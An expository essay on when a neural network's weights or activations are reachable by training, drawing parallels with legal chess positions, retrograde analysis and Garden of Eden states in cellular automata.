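# Reachability of a neural network's internal states under training

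## What it means for an internal state to be reachable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that adjusts them. An internal state of a network is reachable if training under stated rules could have produced it. Similarly, a chess position is legal if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the starting position. Reachability is harder to define for networks because "internal state" can mean two different things and there is no single set of rules for training.

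### Weights, activations and training

Networks turn numbers into numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of sorting pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, and the network has to map them to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Layers of simple units do the work in between. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds one more number (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write this as

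a_i = ReLU(Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i)

where a_j is the output of unit j in the previous layer. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts biases as well as weights, so "weights" will cover both from here on, and one setting of all of them is a point in *weight space*.

A layer's *activation* is the vector of its units' outputs for a particular input. It changes with every input, even though the weights stay the same. A coarser description records only which ReLU units are on (positive) and which are off (zero). Ten units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these on/off patterns for one input. The number for a whole dataset is far larger but still finite, as *No bad local minima* (2016) sets out in its definition of an activation pattern.

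A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has one input x, one hidden ReLU unit with weight w, an output weight v and no biases. The hidden activation is h = ReLU(wx) and the output is vh. Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For a target y, take ½(vh − y)². The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and gradient descent takes a step against it:

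new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Suppose the weights start at w = v = 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 1. The hidden activation is 2, the output is 2 and the loss is 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves both weights to 0.8. The output falls to 1.28 and the loss to about 0.04. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. When a ReLU unit is off for every example in the batch, the slopes for its weights are zero, so those weights do not change. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) uses this fact in its proofs.

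### Training beside chess

| Chess | Training |
|---|---|
| starting position | initial weights, usually random |
| move | one update of the weights |
| rules of the game | permitted starts, data, optimiser, step sizes and number of steps |
| record of the moves | record of the weights and batches at each step |
| position | internal state |

The standard form of the fourth row is an *execution trace*, which *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes as the sequence of weights and batches from random initialization to the finished model. Anyone who has the trace can recompute each step from the one before.

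A chess position includes whose turn it is and who may still castle, as well as where the pieces are. Similarly, a training state includes more than the network's weights. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* (Wang, 2026) lists the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the step counter, the schedule of step sizes, the random number streams and the position in the data. Any of these can change the next update, so the same weights may belong to several different training states.

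Activations have no real counterpart on the board, because an activation belongs to the weights and an input together.

### Three kinds of reachability

Call a starting point in weight space, followed by a finite sequence of updates that keep to the stated rules, a *permitted run*. Write h(θ, x) for the activation that a chosen layer computes on input x with weights θ. Two sets then capture the problem:

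R = all weights θ that some permitted run ends at or passes through

A = all activations h such that h = h(θ, x) for some θ in R and some permitted input x

Weights in R are *weight-reachable*. An activation is *input-reachable* if some permitted input produces it with the weights fixed at a particular setting. It is *training-reachable* if it belongs to A, meaning that some permitted training run and input together produce it.

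In the small network, an activation can be training-reachable without being input-reachable at the current weights. Suppose the rules fix the start at w = v = 1, allow at most one step of size 0.1 on a single example, and permit inputs from 0 to 2 and targets from 0 to 1. After the step worked out above, w is 0.8, and the hidden activation can take any value from 0 to 1.6. An activation of 1.8 is therefore not input-reachable at those weights, but it is training-reachable because the initial weights belong to R and the input 1.8 produces it there. One permitted step raises w the most when x = 0.5 and y = 1, which brings it to 1.025. Activations above 2.05 are therefore outside A, as are negative numbers, which ReLU never outputs.

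A proof that no input produces an activation in one trained model doesn't show that training can't make that activation reachable. Excluding the activation from A requires showing that no input produces it at any point of R. Networks that behave alike can also have different internal states. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks that had different early training and then the same final training data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations stayed measurably different, and in a stress test the difference persisted through 50,000 further shared updates.

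### Proving it either way

A single permitted training run that reaches a state proves that the state is reachable. Proving a state unreachable requires a property that the state lacks but every state reached by a permitted run has. A long search that finds no run reaching the state is only weak evidence that it is unreachable.

In the small network, equality of the two weights is such a property. When the unit is on, h equals wx, so the slope for w is (vh − y)vx and the slope for v is (vh − y)wx. These are equal whenever w = v. When the unit is off, both slopes are zero. A run that starts with equal weights therefore subtracts the same amount from each at every step and keeps them equal, whatever the data and the step size. This shows, without examining individual runs, that the weights w = 1, v = 0.5 are unreachable from w = v = 1.

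The same kind of argument works for much larger networks. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, study sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data or the loss. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For example, two units with identical weights stay identical. For a generic model that is linear in its weights, they prove that the only such set is the whole weight space, so this kind of argument cannot show that any state of that model is unreachable.

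On/off states can also be unreachable. *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (2022) proves that in a small ReLU network under gradient flow, a unit that is on for some inputs never turns off for all of them in finite time.

A property shared by all reachable states usually gives a test for unreachability that is *sound but incomplete*. If training starts with w = v, any state where w ≠ v is unreachable, but some states where w = v may be unreachable too. For example, no single permitted step leads from w = v = 1 to w = v = 5.

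### Exact, approximate and probable

The weights w = 1, v = 0.999 are also unreachable from w = v = 1, although they are only 0.001 away from that starting point. Exact unreachability can therefore be of almost no practical interest. Showing that no run comes within some distance ε of a state is a much stronger result.

Rounding also makes exact reachability harder to prove. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. As a result, the same training recipe gives slightly different weights on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this obstacle for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum, the handling of very small numbers and the stream of random numbers, so that an auditor can replay any single training step on ordinary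 hardware and match it bit for bit. The published run can serve as a proof of exact reachability for that model, provided that auditors between them check every step.

Most verification checks reachability only approximately. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) has a verifier re-run parts of a training log and accept each part if the recomputed weights land within a set distance of the logged ones. As Wang notes, this kind of closeness is not transitive. One state can be within ε of a second, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are further than ε apart. A log may therefore pass the check at every step and still end at a state that no exact run reaches. Showing that a log could have produced a state also doesn't prove that it did. Suliman and colleagues examine attacks that replace the batches in a log with different ones that have nearly the same effect on the weights, which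 makes a false history look possible. They found that existing attacks leave errors that are often orders of magnitude larger than rounding errors, so a careful verifier would notice them.

An outcome of training can be possible and still *almost surely* not happen. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that gradient flow can drive a neuron's weights to zero, or ever closer to it, but only from a set of starting points that has probability zero under any ordinary random initialization. Such statements about probability are only approximate on a real computer, which can store only finitely many numbers.

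A training run's typical appearance is weak evidence that it took place. Because two honest runs from different random starts never end at the same weights, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, check whether a submitted run resembles a genuine one. Their statistical detectors could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine gradient statistics. Re-running randomly chosen segments did catch these fabrications. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, k random checks find at least one fabricated segment with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^k.

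### How much the rules decide

All of this depends on what is permitted, and small changes can matter a great deal. Without the one-step limit, suitable examples can push w and v in the small network upwards without bound, so every activation from zero up becomes training-reachable. If the step size is instead changed from 0.1 to 1, a single step on x = 2, y = 0 takes both weights from 1 to −3. The unit is then off for every positive input, and no later step on the permitted inputs can turn it back on. Under gradient flow, this network could not reach that state in finite time.

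If the starting point can be chosen freely, all weights are reachable, because a run of zero steps ends at the weights it began with. Even without that trick, Josz and Ouyang (2025), in *Reachability of gradient descent*, prove for a broad class of smooth loss functions that gradient descent can converge to any local minimum from some other starting point, if the steps are small enough and do not shrink too fast. Large steps may exclude some minima. Freedom to redesign the network is more powerful still. According to *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020), if any algorithm can compute good weights from the data, then gradient descent on a suitably extended network can compute them too.

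Tight rules shrink R. If they fix the starting point, the data, the data order, the optimiser and the arithmetic, R contains only the points along one training run. The interesting cases lie between loose and tight rules, and a claim that a state is unreachable means little unless its author specifies the rules.

### Why edited activations raise the question

The practical reason to ask whether a state is reachable comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, replaces part of an activation with its value from another input and watches how the output changes. In activation steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activation. Researchers treat the results of both methods as evidence about the unedited model. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*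 (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that this assumes the edited state is realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. Some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

Work on this problem has mostly held the weights fixed. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under stated assumptions that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces a language model's steered activations. This result concerns input-reachability. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) use "reachable" in another sense, for the states that an experimenter's interventions produce.

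Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no study that directly tests whether activations are training-reachable. The closest is probably *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which examines when steering can imitate fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It uses the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's as the target for an edit. Edits placed after each whole block of the network came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04 per cent as many trained parameters. The paper also proves, for a simplified layer, that steering and fine-tuning can each express changes that the other cannot.

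That last result concerns the layer's response to all inputs at once, so it does not prove that any edited activation is unreachable. Membership of A requires only that one permitted run and one input yield the activation. Adila and colleagues also start from activations that training has already produced and look for edits to match them. The reverse problem, finding a training run that produces a given edited activation, remains untested.

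## How chess decides whether a position is legal

Under the Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), in force since January 2023, a position is illegal "when it cannot have been reached by any series of ...". FIDE, the international chess federation, was still discussing a draft of new Laws in August 2026 (FIDE, 2026), and the decisions of its General Assembly that September include no new text.

Under FIDE's definition, a position is legal if any series of legal moves could have led to it, even if the moves are not sensible and no players made them. Smythe gives an example in *Illegal Positions*, a discussion on a US Chess forum. White advances the queen's pawn, Black puts a knight on a square it cannot reach, White advances the king's pawn, and Black puts the knight back where it started. Black has made two illegal moves, but the position is legal because the knight could have gone out and back by legal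 ones. An arbiter who noticed would still restore the position before the first illegal move, because FIDE's competition rules, unlike its definition of an illegal position, depend on the moves actually played.

In the examples below, files are the columns a to h, counted from White's left, and ranks are the rows 1 to 8, counted from White's side. White's pawns start on rank 2 and its pieces on rank 1, in the order rook, knight, bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight, rook. Black's pawns start on rank 7 and its pieces on rank 8, in the same order from file a to file h.

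Many illegal positions break no explicit rule in the Laws. In a forum post, Peter Österlund, who wrote the chess program Texel, gives the example of white pawns on a2, a3 and b2 (petero2, 2022). A white pawn can reach a3 only from a2 or, by capturing, from b2. Pawns never move backwards, so the pawns on a2 and b2 have never moved, and the pawn on a3 cannot have come from either square.

### From visible faults to trapped pieces

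The easiest illegal positions to recognize require almost no reasoning about earlier moves. A white pawn cannot be on rank 1, because White's pawns start on rank 2 and only move forward. It cannot be on rank 8 either, because a pawn that arrives there must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight in the same move. The two kings cannot both be in check, because no player may end a move with their own king under attack. Each piece beyond the starting set must be a promoted pawn, so White cannot have three queens and seven pawns.

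Other faults can be found only by checking how a piece reached its square. Suppose White has all eight pawns, including those on b2 and d2, and a bishop on g5. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, and g5 is dark, so this cannot be the bishop that started on a light square. It cannot be a promoted pawn either, because all eight pawns are still on the board. It must therefore have started on c1. But a bishop can leave c1 only through b2 or d2, and the pawns on those squares have never moved, so the position is illegal.

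This argument fails if White's h-pawn is missing, because a black knight may have captured the original bishop on c1, and the h-pawn may have promoted to the bishop now on g5.

Atashpendar, Schilling and Voigtmann (2016) use a similar example in *Sequencing chess*, where a bishop is away from home while every pawn is still on its starting square. They call this legal but inaccessible, and reserve "illegal" for faults like two kings in check. Under FIDE's definition, such a position is illegal.

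### Counting captures

A pawn changes file only by capturing, and each capture moves it one file sideways and one rank forward. A white pawn on rank r therefore started at most r − 2 files away. To find the least number of captures that White's pawns have made, match each pawn with a different starting file, keep to that limit and make the total sideways distance as small as possible. The position is illegal unless

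smallest total sideways distance ≤ number of missing black men

where "men" means pieces and pawns together.

Suppose White has pawns on a2, a3, a4, d2, e2, f2, g2 and h2. The pawn on a3 came from b2 with one capture, and the pawn on a4 came from c2 with two, so the position is illegal if Black has lost only two men.

A position sometimes passes the count of captures but is still illegal. Suppose White's pawns must have made three captures to reach their squares, and Black has lost exactly three men, including the bishop that started on c8. Black's pawns are still on b7 and d7, so that bishop never left c8. A white pawn could have captured it there only from b7 or d7, which the black pawns have occupied throughout. A white piece other than a pawn must have taken the bishop, so White's pawns can have made at most two of the three captures they needed.

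Counts like these are sound but incomplete tests: a position can pass them all and still be illegal.

### The starting arrangement with Black to move

No legal chess game leads to a position with every piece and pawn on its starting square and Black to move, even though nothing is missing or in an impossible place.

All 32 pieces are on the board, so neither side has captured anything. Every pawn is on its starting square, and pawns can't move backward, so none has moved. The pawns block the bishops, and the pawns and bishops together block the king and queen. Castling, the joint move of king and rook, is impossible because a bishop stands between the king and each rook. Only knights and rooks can have moved.

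A knight's move always takes it to a square of the other colour. So does a rook's move here, because the rook can only step into the neighbouring knight's square when that is empty, and step back again. Let L be the number of White's knights and rooks on light squares. At the start L = 2, and every move by White raises or lowers it by exactly one. L is 2 again in the final arrangement, even if the two knights have changed places, so White has made an even number of moves. The same argument applies to Black.

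White moves first and the players alternate, so when it is Black's turn, White has made exactly one more move than Black. A position with Black to move is therefore illegal if both players must have made an even number of moves to reach it, since two even numbers cannot differ by one.

The same arrangement is legal with White to move. It comes in sixteen versions because each of the four rooks may or may not have moved, and a rook that has moved can no longer take part in castling.

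The argument depends on the bishops being unable to move. If White's king's pawn is on e3 and everything else is at home, the position is legal whoever's turn it is. After 1.e3 it is Black's turn. After 1.e3 Nf6 2.Be2 Ng8 3.Bd3 Nf6 4.Bf1 Ng8, where N is a knight and B a bishop, it is White's turn. The bishop returns home in three moves, which a knight cannot do. The pawn move removes the obstruction, just as a different step size made a new state reachable in the small network. The parity of L plays the same part here as the equality of the two weights did in that network, and training has other conserved quantities that can rule out states.

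### Taking moves back

Retrograde analysis starts from the position and works backwards. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*, call a backward step an "unmove". Most pieces unmove the way they move. When a piece undoes a capture, the captured piece reappears on the square the capturing piece leaves. A pawn can unmove straight back, or diagonally back if it restores a captured piece. The earlier position must also obey the rules, so the player who is not about to move cannot be in check.

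Looking back one move is sometimes enough to show that a position is illegal. Suppose it is White's turn and two black knights attack the white king. Black's last move can have brought only one of them to its square, and it cannot have uncovered an attack by the other, because nothing blocks a knight. The other knight must already have been attacking the king when Black's turn began. The position therefore has no legal predecessor, because White's previous move would have left the king in check.

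Some chess puzzles require longer chains of deduction. In one well-known type, White has a king on c8, a bishop on g1 and a pawn on h2, Black has a king on a8, and Black has just moved. The solver must work out Black's last move and the White move before it.

The black king is Black's only piece, so it made the last move. It must have come from a7, because b7 and b8 are next to the white king. On a7 it was in check from the bishop on g1, and White's previous move must have created that check. The bishop cannot have just arrived from h2, because the pawn there has never moved, and from anywhere else on the diagonal it would already have been giving check. So another white piece moved off the diagonal and uncovered the attack. That piece is no longer on the board, so the black king must have captured it on a8. Only a knight on b6 could have moved from the diagonal to a8, so White played the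 knight from b6 to a8 and the king took it.

This establishes only one move by each side. Proving that the whole position is legal would require tracing moves back to the starting position. The number of possible histories grows along the way, because a captured piece could often have been any of several types.

The usual proof of legality is a *proof game*, a complete legal game that ends in the position. It need not resemble good play, and anyone can check it move by move. The four-move game given above for the pawn on e3 is an example. Puzzle composers look for positions with only one shortest proof game, and the solution often contradicts a natural guess about which piece is which. After 1.Nf3 e5 2.Nxe5 Ne7 3.Nxd7 Nec6 4.Nxb8 Nxb8, where x marks a capture, the black knight on b8 is the one that started on g8, though it looks as if it had never moved. It replaced the original b8 knight,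 which White captured.

### How many positions are legal

A proof game shows that a particular position is legal. To estimate how many positions are legal, the computer scientist John Tromp sampled positions at random and determined whether each one was legal. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes the method.

Each square of a chessboard can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are 13⁶⁴ ways to fill the board, or about 2 × 10⁷¹. Legal positions are so rare among them that no practical random sample would contain any. Tromp therefore built a much smaller set of N ≈ 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ candidates that includes every legal position, along with a procedure that turns each whole number below N into a different candidate. Choosing one of these numbers at random gives every candidate the same chance of being selected.

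Tromp and Österlund examined two million candidates. Quick automatic checks left 190,447 that might be legal. Of these, 112,754 turned out to be legal and 77,693 illegal, so about 41 per cent of the positions that passed the quick checks were illegal for deeper reasons. A few positions appear in the candidate set more than once. If a legal position appears m times, it counts as 1/m in the estimate:

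number of legal positions ≈ N × (sum of 1/m over the legal positions in the sample) / 2,000,000

The estimate is 4.82 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.027 × 10⁴⁴, or about 0.6 per cent. The margin covers sampling error and assumes that the sampled positions were classified correctly as legal or illegal.

Some legal positions were wrongly judged illegal. An earlier sample of 10,000 positions had left several hundred hard cases, which Tromp settled in *On the number of chess positions* with proof games or sketched proofs of illegality. Tromp later found proof games for five of the about 386 positions sketched as illegal, and offered $64 for a proof game for any of the remaining 381. The automatic checker also had a bug that occasionally made it reject legal positions. Tromp says elsewhere that proving a position illegal can take many pages of case analysis, and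 that a single overlooked possibility invalidates the proof.

The larger samples were checked with Texel, a program that looks for an outline that any proof game would have to follow. The position is illegal if no such outline exists; otherwise, the program still has to find the game. Österlund estimated that checking 100 million positions, enough for one more digit of accuracy, would take about 100 days on a 24-core computer and leave about 6,500 cases to settle by hand. About 1,200 of those would probably be illegal.

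Older counts covered different sets of positions. Claude Shannon's 1950 figure of roughly 10⁴³ included some illegal positions, such as those with pawns on the first rank, and left out positions that arise from captures and promotions, as *Number of Unique Legal Positions in chess endgames* explains. The mathematician Daniel Gourion proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ legal diagrams without promotion, which is less than a ten-millionth of Tromp's estimate. A diagram leaves out whose turn it is and who may castle, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Nearly all legal positions depend on promotions, often several, and look nothing like positions from an ordinary game.

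### Why no quick general test is likely

Brunner and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide legality as the board grows. They used boards of n by n squares, with each side's pieces filling its first rank and its pawns the second, and proved that deciding whether a position is reachable is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. If a fast method could decide legality on boards of every size, every problem in PSPACE would have a fast method too, which most computer scientists think very unlikely.

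The problem needs no more memory than that because a program can guess a game one move at a time and store only the current position. Savitch's theorem shows that a program can also solve the problem without guessing, using not much more memory.

The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE translates another puzzle, Subway Shuffle, into chess. Earlier work had shown that Subway Shuffle is PSPACE-complete. In this puzzle, coloured tokens sit at the junctions of a network of one-way tracks, with one junction empty. A token may move into the empty junction along a track of its own colour, and the track then reverses direction. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of moves takes a token across a marked track.

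In the chess version, a line of bishops represents each track. When every bishop in the line takes back a one-square move, this has the same effect as a token travelling from one end to the other. A knight or a rook on a junction square represents a token of one colour or the other, and walls of pawns, rooks and bishops hold everything in place. If the marked track can be used, a knight moves into an empty square and others follow. A pawn can then take back a capture, which lets queens out, and the walls open up until every piece can return to its starting square. If the puzzle has no solution, the pieces stay stuck and the position is illegal.

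Pieces are harder to jam when moves run backwards. A pawn in the middle of the board can take back a capture whenever the square diagonally behind it is free, and every other piece can step back into a neighbouring file if there is room. Brunner and colleagues show that in a cluster away from the first and last two ranks, at least one piece can always move if the file beside the cluster is empty. They therefore had to extend the walls to the edge of the board. They also had to spread the pawns thinly enough to pass the capture count, because otherwise the position would have been illegal whatever the answer to the puzzle.

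Even when a proof game exists, it can be far too long to write down. Brunner and colleagues cite examples by Yaroslav Shitov of two legal positions on large boards that are exponentially many moves apart. The theorem is about the worst cases on ever larger boards, and it makes it very unlikely that a short list of tests could catch every illegal position. Neither result shows that any particular position on an ordinary board is hard to classify as legal or illegal, and Tromp and Österlund classified two million of them.

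### Legal but almost never played

FIDE's definition does not depend on how likely a position is. To examine likelihood, Atashpendar and colleagues studied how easily legal moves lead from one position to another. They took positions from games of random legal moves and from a database of about two million games between people. All the positions were between 5 and 50 plies into the game (a ply is one move by one player). They discarded pairs whose pawn structure or piece counts obviously ruled out a path from one position to the other, then sampled 4,000 pairs from random play and 3,000 from real games.

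Random play from the first position would almost never reach the second. Their method therefore guides random play towards the target in stages, each time continuing from lines that have come closer to it. They found a route for 79 per cent of the random-play pairs and 85 per cent of the pairs from real games. Some of the remaining pairs may still be connected, because the search could miss routes and treated any positions more than 120 plies apart as unconnected.

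Route lengths had two peaks for random play, at about 20 and 45 plies, and one clear peak for real games, at about 18. The researchers infer that the positions form pockets, with short routes inside each pocket and long, rare ones between them. Pawns are the main reason, since they never move back. Pairs of positions from openings with different pawn structures were further apart than pairs from similar openings.

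The size of the pockets is much less certain. In a random network of N positions where each leads to z others, the typical distance ℓ between two positions is about ln N / ln z, so N is roughly z^ℓ. With z ≈ 22 and a corrected distance of 35 plies, Atashpendar and colleagues get 10⁴⁷ reachable positions, and they estimate that a pocket contains around 10⁻²⁰ of the total. Tromp's later count is about 200 times lower than their total. An error of less than two plies in ℓ would explain the difference, so the pocket share is also a rough guess.

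The contrast between random and real play is better supported. A player in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves, but in the database each position led on average to only slightly more than one next position. The routes found between real positions almost certainly passed through positions that people rarely reach, and a chess engine's assessment fluctuated widely along them. Strong players also keep their pawn structure fixed for much longer than random play does. No rule requires this, so it cannot be used to prove any position illegal, but it limits real games to a tiny fraction of what the rules allow.

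## States with no predecessor in cellular automata

Cellular automata can have states that no earlier state could have produced, just as a chess position with two knights checking the king is illegal because no legal position can come before it. The rules of cellular automata are simple enough that mathematicians have proved when such states exist.

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, usually infinite, in which each cell has one of finitely many states. At each step, all the cells update at once. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and the states of certain nearby cells, and every cell follows the same rule. A *configuration* gives the state of every cell. It has exactly one successor but may have no predecessor, one, or many.

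A configuration with no predecessor is called a *Garden of Eden*, a name that the statistician John Tukey coined. *The Garden of Eden theorem* (Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert, 2017) explains that such a configuration can occur only at time 0. An *orphan* is a finite pattern that never appears in the successor of any configuration, so any configuration that contains an orphan is a Garden of Eden.

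Every Garden of Eden also contains an orphan, so a finite pattern is always enough to prove that a configuration has no predecessor, even on an infinite grid. If every finite piece of a configuration had a predecessor, we could choose predecessors for larger and larger pieces that agree on more and more cells, because each cell has only finitely many states. In the limit, these would form a predecessor of the whole configuration.

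### A three-cell orphan

In one cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its right neighbour are both 1, and otherwise becomes 0. For example, 1110 surrounded by zeros becomes 1100.

The pattern 101 is an orphan. Its first cell can be 1 only if the first and second cells were both 1 before. The second cell is now 0, so the third cell must have been 0. But the third cell can be 1 now only if it was 1 before.

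Extending each run of 1s by one cell to the right gives a predecessor for any pattern that does not contain 101. The runs in such a pattern are at least two zeros apart, so the extended runs don't merge, and the next step removes the added cells. Checking for 101 is therefore a complete test for a missing predecessor, unlike counting captures in chess.

Orphans, which are patterns with no predecessor, are rare at short lengths but become common as length increases. Of the 1,024 patterns of ten cells, 351 have a predecessor. The share with a predecessor falls to about 9 per cent for twenty cells and to less than three in a million for a hundred cells.

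### The Moore–Myhill theorem

Two different finite patterns are *twins* if replacing one with the other never changes the successor, whatever surrounds them. In the row of cells above, 000 and 010 are twins because the 1 in 010 has a 0 on each side, so it disappears without affecting any other cell.

Edward Moore and John Myhill proved in the early 1960s that an automaton on a line, a square grid or a higher-dimensional equivalent has a Garden of Eden if and only if it has twins. The usual statement is that the update is *surjective* (every configuration has a predecessor) if and only if it is *pre-injective* (two configurations that differ in only finitely many cells never have the same successor).

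An update can fail to be injective and still have no twins, because twins differ in only finitely many cells. This happens if a cell instead becomes 1 when exactly one of it and its right neighbour is 1. Choosing the state of one cell in a predecessor then fixes all the others, so every configuration has exactly two predecessors and there is no Garden of Eden. The two predecessors differ in every cell, so they are not twins.

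Moore proved by counting that twins imply an orphan. In the original example, 18 cells divided into six blocks of three have 8⁶ = 262,144 possible patterns. Each pattern depends on the previous states of the same 18 cells and of one more cell on the right. Replacing a block 010 with its twin 000 does not change the outcome, so every pattern that has a predecessor has one with no 010 block. There are only 2 × 7⁶ = 235,298 such predecessors, so at least 26,846 patterns are orphans.

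With m blocks, there are 2 × 7ᵐ predecessors to compare with 8ᵐ patterns. The factor of 2 comes from the extra cell at the edge. On a square grid, the edge gets longer as the region grows, but the area grows faster, so the patterns still outnumber the predecessors once the region is large enough.

Myhill proved the converse, also by counting. If an automaton has an orphan, a large region has fewer possible successors than starting patterns, because no successor can contain the orphan. Two starting patterns must therefore share a successor.

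Both proofs need regions whose boundaries are small compared with their size. Some grids on the hyperbolic plane have no such regions, and some automata on these grids have twins but no Garden of Eden. Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert describe later work that extended the theorem to grids built from *amenable* groups, which have such regions, and showed that it fails for all other groups.

The theorem also requires every cell to follow the same rule. *On the surjunctivity and the Garden of Eden theorem* (2025) notes that it can fail when the rule varies from cell to cell. For example, suppose that in a row of cells numbered from left to right, cell 0 and those to its left keep their states, while every cell further right copies its left neighbour. No two configurations have the same successor, so there are no twins. But cells 0 and 1 are always equal after a step, so any configuration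 in which they differ is a Garden of Eden. The paper proves that in one dimension the theorem still holds if every stretch of the arrangement of rules occurs again elsewhere. A network's weights do not all follow the same rule and are not cells on a uniform grid, so the theorem does not directly apply to predecessors of weights.

### Searching for orphans

In one dimension, an algorithm can decide whether a rule has any orphans. It reads a pattern from left to right and keeps a list of the values that the next cell of a predecessor could have. For 101, the list starts as {0, 1}. After the first 1 it is {1}, after the 0 it is {0}, and after the last 1 it is empty, so the pattern is an orphan. For rules that depend on more cells, the list contains short strings instead of single values. There are finitely many possible lists, so the algorithm can work out which lists lead to which and check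 whether the starting list can lead to the empty one.

In two dimensions, a computer can still decide whether a particular finite pattern is an orphan by trying every possible predecessor. But Jarkko Kari proved in the early 1990s that no algorithm can decide for every two-dimensional rule whether it has any orphans. A search through larger and larger patterns will find an orphan if one exists, but it may never end if there are none.

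### Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an infinite square grid. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three of them are.

*Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (Beer, 2022) gives a simple pair of twins in Life: a 5 by 5 block of dead cells, and the same block with one live cell in the centre. The Moore–Myhill theorem therefore guaranteed that Life had Gardens of Eden before anyone had found one. Roger Banks and others at MIT found the first in 1971, according to LifeWiki's *Garden of Eden*. It measured 33 by 9 cells, 226 of them live, and its last five columns later turned out to be unnecessary. Computer searches have since found much smaller ones.

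| Record | Size | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| fewest live cells | 45, in an 11 × 11 box | Nicolay Beluchenko, 2009 |
| smallest box | 12 × 8 | Steven Eker, 2016 |
| fewest rows | 5, with 45 columns | Steven Eker, 2016 |
| fewest specified cells, live or dead | 88 | Steven Eker, 2017 |

Flammenkamp's *Garden of Eden / Orphan* gives the same figures for live cells, specified cells and the smallest box. No Garden of Eden fits inside a 7 by 7 box, and Beer argues heuristically that an 8 by 8 example probably doesn't exist either. Andrew Wade proved in 2023 that no orphan is four rows high. As with illegal chess positions, it is easy to claim wrongly that a pattern has no predecessor. One supposed orphan from 1973, measuring 122 by 6 cells, turned out to have exactly one predecessor.

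A sufficiently large random pattern in Life almost certainly contains an orphan, even though the smallest orphans are hard to find. Conway made this point in a 1992 letter, quoted by Goucher (2022) in *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled*, saying that experience suggests there are no orphans when in fact almost all configurations are orphans.

Checking whether a large pattern is an orphan can also be hard. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, prove that recognizing Life's orphans is *coNP-complete*, so a fast general method would mean that P = NP. A single predecessor proves that a pattern is not an orphan and is quick to check. No known method gives a comparably short proof for every orphan.

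### Having a predecessor is not enough

A state can have a predecessor and still be unreachable from a particular starting state. In the fifteen puzzle, fifteen numbered tiles and one gap fill a 4 by 4 frame, and each move slides a tile into the gap. Sliding the tile back undoes the move, so every position has a predecessor. But of the 16! positions (about 2.1 × 10¹³), half are unreachable from the solved one.

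The proof uses parity, as did the argument about knights and rooks in chess. If the frame is coloured like a chessboard, each move swaps the gap with a tile and takes the gap to a square of the other colour. The gap can therefore return to its original corner only after an even number of swaps. Exchanging only tiles 14 and 15 takes one swap, and no arrangement can result from both an odd and an even number of swaps, so the position with only those tiles exchanged is unreachable. Exchanging the same two tiles pairs each position of the right parity with one of the wrong parity, so parity rules out exactly half of the positions, and all the others are reachable.

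A state may also have predecessors that themselves have none. In the row of cells, 1001 can come only from 11011, which contains the orphan 101, so 1001 can appear at time 1 but never later. If n zeros separate the two 1s, the pattern can appear no later than time n − 1. The same difficulty arises in retrograde analysis in chess, where a position may pass every check a few moves back but fail further back.

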